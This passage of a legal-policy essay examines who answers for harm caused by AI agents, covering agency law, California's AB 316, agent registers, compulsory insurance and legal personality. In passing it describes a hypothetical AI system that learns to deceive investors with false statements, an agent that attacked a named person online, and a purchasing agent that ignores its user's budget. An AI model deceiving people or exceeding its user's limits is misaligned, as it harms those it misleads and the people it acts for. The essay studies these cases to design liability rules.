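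But under the same Restatement, published in 2006, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. The Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present", and scholars have argued about the question for decades. Kolt therefore draws questions and principles from agency law without claiming that it already applies to AI.

The difficulty is that software has no legal duties. If a human buyer had ordered the candles, the shop could have sued the buyer for ignoring the budget. If the wholesaler had no good reason to think that the buyer was authorised to spend so much, the shop might not have been bound by the contract, and the wholesaler could have sued the buyer for claiming authority they lacked. If the buyer had lied about the shop's finances to get credit, the wholesaler could have sued both the buyer and the shop. An AI agent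 cannot be sued in the first two cases, and in the third it has committed no legal wrong for which the shop could be liable.

English lawyers have reached the same conclusion about vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's central conclusion is that existing English law can generally deal with these harms. *AI and liability* (2026), an account by another firm, Mishcon de Reya, explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable. A company can therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses an AI system, but not for the system.

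Copying agency law without changes could also reward carelessness. Traditionally, a principal who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warned that a company could therefore avoid liability by failing to control its AI. Simon Chesterman observed that principals do not answer for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, which are the acts that cause most concern with AI.

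A principal can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI. On that view, failing to control an agent is itself a wrong. But the American rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. The British taskforce expects responsibility to move to the developer instead of disappearing. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

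English law also imposes some duties that cannot be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The taskforce concluded that if an AI system caused the harm a hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital would probably be liable even if it took care in deciding to use the system. But such duties exist only in a few relationships, and a shop does not owe one to its wholesaler.

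A legislature could solve the problem more directly by borrowing the British Automated Vehicles Act's comparison with an imaginary human driver. A law on agents could make the deployer answer for any act that would have been a civil wrong if a human employee had done it. The software would not need duties of its own, because the court would compare it with an imaginary employee. This would resemble Dutch functional perpetration, but the court would not have to decide whether the deployer had accepted the act.

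This works less well for wrongs that depend on what someone knew. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, the Law Commission, describes a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money. No human reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors this way knowingly or recklessly, but nobody at the company knew about the statements, and the risk may have seemed remote. A court cannot sensibly convict someone by inventing the thoughts of an imaginary employee. It would be better to make the company compensate the investors regardless of what anyone knew, and to punish only people who knew or ignored an obvious risk.

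It may also be unclear who the principal is. The shop owner gave the purchasing agent its goal, but the provider gave it standing instructions to prefer bulk discounts. If the wholesaler's sales agent came from the same provider, that provider's software would be on both sides of the negotiation. Human agents can deal with such conflicts by getting every principal's consent, but Kolt considers this impractical for a system with millions of users.

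Outsiders can reasonably treat the shop as the principal, since the agent was doing the shop's errand. But that only helps the wholesaler hold the shop to the order. The owner's complaint is that the agent served the shop badly. A human agent would have owed the owner a duty of care, and to give the owner an equivalent claim, the law would have to place that duty on the provider. Kolt's test for allocating liability supports the same result, because it is based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

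### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has addressed one narrow part of this problem. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

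AB 316's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. That includes both spam filters and purchasing agents. A definition this broad would be useless for deciding when a vehicle may operate without a driver, but it does little harm here because AB 316 only removes a defense.

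The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this excuse, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature responded in September 2025 by amending the bill to let defendants still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

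The Law Commission's paper describes a case in which a household robot injures a baby while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. In California, AB 316 would prevent the makers from arguing that the robot did it by itself. They could still argue that they had taken every reasonable precaution, and the parents would probably lose if negligence were their only claim. AB 316 would not help the parents with this, though California's product liability law might.

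The law changes the evidence in a dispute as well as the wording of the defence. The candle agent's provider could no longer argue that the agent made its own decision, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent would read the word "budget". It would then have to discuss its tests, its logs and earlier complaints, and the shop could ask to see them.

AB 316 probably also prevents a company from asking a jury to assign part of the blame to its own software. The company may still point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", as Tesla did when it blamed the driver in the Benavides case. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may become an early test of how broadly the law applies.

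### Number plates for agents

All these rules assume that the injured person can find somebody to sue. A register of AI agents would work roughly like this:

1. A provider registers with an authority and gives its name, its address and perhaps proof of insurance.
2. The authority issues a digital certificate, and each of the provider's agents receives a secret key with which it signs its requests.
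3. A bank or marketplace checks the signature, and whether the certificate is still valid, before it accepts an order.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim reports its number, and the authority identifies the provider. The authority can also cancel the certificate.

The secret key is necessary because software is easy to copy. Anybody could give a thousand agents the same name in a second, whereas a car with a false number plate still has to be driven somewhere. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose work Kolt discusses, propose combining such identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

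The revised version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends that every agent have its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, record whether the agent is acting for itself or for a particular user, and keep all identities in one central system. Permissions should be narrow, temporary and non-transferable, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A ministry press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced the framework in January, and the regulator IMDA revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies.

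This is sensible advice for a company that wants to know what its own agents are doing, but it helps outsiders less. If a company links an agent only to a supervising agent, somebody still has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. The register also belongs to the company, so a wholesaler cannot consult it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

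IMDA also acknowledges that most login systems assume one person with fixed permissions, and work badly for an agent that serves several people with different rights or creates further agents to help it. Some companies in the framework's case studies avoid the problem by keeping agents apart. The drug company MSD, for example, by default confines agents built into other firms' software to that software, because their behaviour across several systems may be untested.

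Companies are building parts of such a system. IMDA cites Microsoft and Alibaba products that extend staff identity systems to agents. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, now uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give software limited access without handing over a password. In February 2026 the American standards institute NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes work on identity and authorisation.

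Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what a user has authorised in a digitally signed "mandate", which can set limits for purchases the agent makes alone. A month later, Visa published a protocol that helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. A mandate that capped the total the gift shop could owe at €4,000 would have been much clearer evidence than the owner's one-line instruction, and would have let the marketplace reject the candle order automatically.

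The most serious objection to identifiers is that they let powerful companies shut out competitors. Amazon has already tried to keep out Perplexity's agent. If every agent had to identify itself, a large marketplace could admit only its own agents, and shoppers could no longer have an independent agent compare prices there.

An agent's certificate could work like a car's number plate, which a passer-by can read without learning the keeper's name. The certificate could prove that a registered company answers for the agent without revealing which company, unless the agent causes harm. A private car park cannot demand that all cars come from one manufacturer, and competition law or a specific rule could similarly require large marketplaces to accept any agent with a valid certificate. A marketplace might then have to accept a provider it had good reason to refuse, such as one that had repeatedly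 committed fraud, so the authority would have to deal with complaints quickly.

Registration becomes much more useful if sensitive services require it. A legislature could bar an agent from sending money, taking on credit or opening accounts until an authorised entity, similar to the British authorised self-driving entity, accepts responsibility for it. Banks and marketplaces would enforce the rule by refusing agents that have no such entity. The rule would also reach some operators who are now untraceable, since even an agent running on free software at home needs a payment service to spend money.

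The list has to include credit, because a rule that covered only payments would not have stopped the candle order. Publishing is harder to include. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only a GitHub account and a place to post. But a law requiring an authorised company behind every automated post would also restrict harmless programs and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

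An authorised entity can still run out of money. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, explicitly modelled on car insurance, with a fund for cases without insurance. In 2020 it asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. The European Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability and planned only to reconsider it later.

Under such a scheme, the provider would need an insurance policy for the purchasing agent before selling it. As with automated cars in Britain, the insurer would pay the shop first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer would also have a reason to prevent losses. It might, for instance, refuse to cover a purchasing agent without a spending cap, and so impose a safety rule before any regulator did.

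Motor insurance works well partly because of features that insurance for AI agents mostly lacks:

| Feature | Motor insurance | Insurance for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss records | Decades of claims, sorted by driver, vehicle and place | Few claims, some about models that providers have since replaced |
| Measure of exposure | Vehicles, years and kilometres | No agreed measure |
| Size of a loss | Mostly limited by what a vehicle can hit | Anything from a wrong refund to a wiped database |
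| Timing of losses | Mostly separate crashes | One faulty update can affect every customer overnight |
| Proof of cover | Police can check it from the number plate | Usually nothing to check |

The hardest of these problems may be that many claims can arrive at once. An insurer can pay for one crash because thousands of other motorists paid premiums and did not crash that day. If a new model makes every purchasing agent ignore credit, all the customers may claim in the same week. Self-driving cars that share software carry a similar risk, but the regulator can take them off the road after the first few crashes. Purchasing agents could place thousands of orders before anyone noticed the first delivery.

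Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses caused by faulty chatbots. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain. Making insurance compulsory would in effect ban agents if no insurer sold it, and would in effect let insurers decide who may build agents if only a few did.

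These objections are strong against compulsory insurance for every agent, but much weaker if the duty covers one function up to a fixed sum. Suppose the law required cover only for commitments that an agent makes beyond its user's spending limit, up to €100,000 per customer. The insurer could measure its exposure in euros and would soon have useful loss records. A cap on the total payout for each event would limit the insurer's losses from a faulty update, although some customers would then recover only part of their losses. The policy would not cover a leaked customer list or a defamatory post, which are harder to price.

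A compensation fund could pay people whom insurance does not reach, such as the victim of an agent with an anonymous operator. The obvious companies to levy are the large model developers and agent providers, because they are easy to find and can pass on the cost. They could fairly object that their customers would be subsidising people who run free software and avoid the levy, and that a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. A legislature could partly meet these objections by charging companies with bad records more and by letting the fund recover money from anyone it later identifies as responsible. It could also limit payments to serious harm, and use public money to cover part of the cost where openly released models benefit everyone.

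### Legal personality for AI systems

Some lawyers have suggested making the AI system itself answerable, as a legal person. A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued. Non-human legal persons already include companies, and the Law Commission mentions Indian temples and a New Zealand river. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in its 2017 resolution, and a group of experts replied in an open letter that it would be ethically and legally inappropriate.

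The Law Commission calls the idea "perhaps radical" and does not recommend it. It discusses the idea because so many of the problems in its paper arise from the fact that AI systems cannot be sued or prosecuted. It gives three reasons in favour:

- Personality could fill gaps in which no human or company is liable.
- Developers might innovate more if the AI system bore the liability instead of them.
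- A system that could itself be liable might have an incentive to behave safely.

The first reason is the strongest, but it holds only if every gap in liability needs filling. As the Law Commission points out, people and companies also cause harm for which nobody is liable, and the law often accepts this. The household robot's makers might escape liability because they were careful, as a careful motorist sometimes does. If legislators find that result unacceptable for robots, they can make the manufacturer liable without proof of fault instead of making the robot a legal person.

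The second reason adds little, because developers can already limit their liability by putting a risky product in a separate company. The third depends on how engineers build the system. Legal writers whom Kolt cites argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if its designers have included the penalty among the things it tries to minimise. Oliver objects that an agent built to protect its own money would no longer protect only its user's, which creates the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

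The Law Commission gives two reasons against granting AI systems legal personality. Letting them hold money would be difficult in practice, and companies might use them as "liability shields". Suppose the purchasing agent were a legal person with €500 in its account. The gift shop could sue it, win a judgment for €40,000 and collect only €500, while the provider that built the agent and earned the subscription fees kept its profits. The provider could then delete the agent and start another.

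Supporters can reply that companies pose the same danger, and that the law regulates them rather than abolishing them. English law treats limited liability as a privilege, in return for which a company must register, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. The Law Commission thinks that AI systems with owners would probably need something similar. A legislature could also require a minimum amount of capital or compulsory insurance, so that the agent could pay for ordinary losses.

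Even then, someone would have to decide which systems qualify. Theorists have proposed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria, but none is easy to measure. An agent that runs as a thousand copies, or whose provider replaces its model every few months, might count as one legal person, a thousand, or a series of different ones. Courts would also need a standard of care for a system that is better than a human professional at some things and worse at others.

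The safeguards further weaken the case for legal personality. If the law already requires a registered owner, named people in control and enough money or insurance to pay claims, an injured person has somebody to sue other than the software. Personality would then mainly limit how much the owner can lose.
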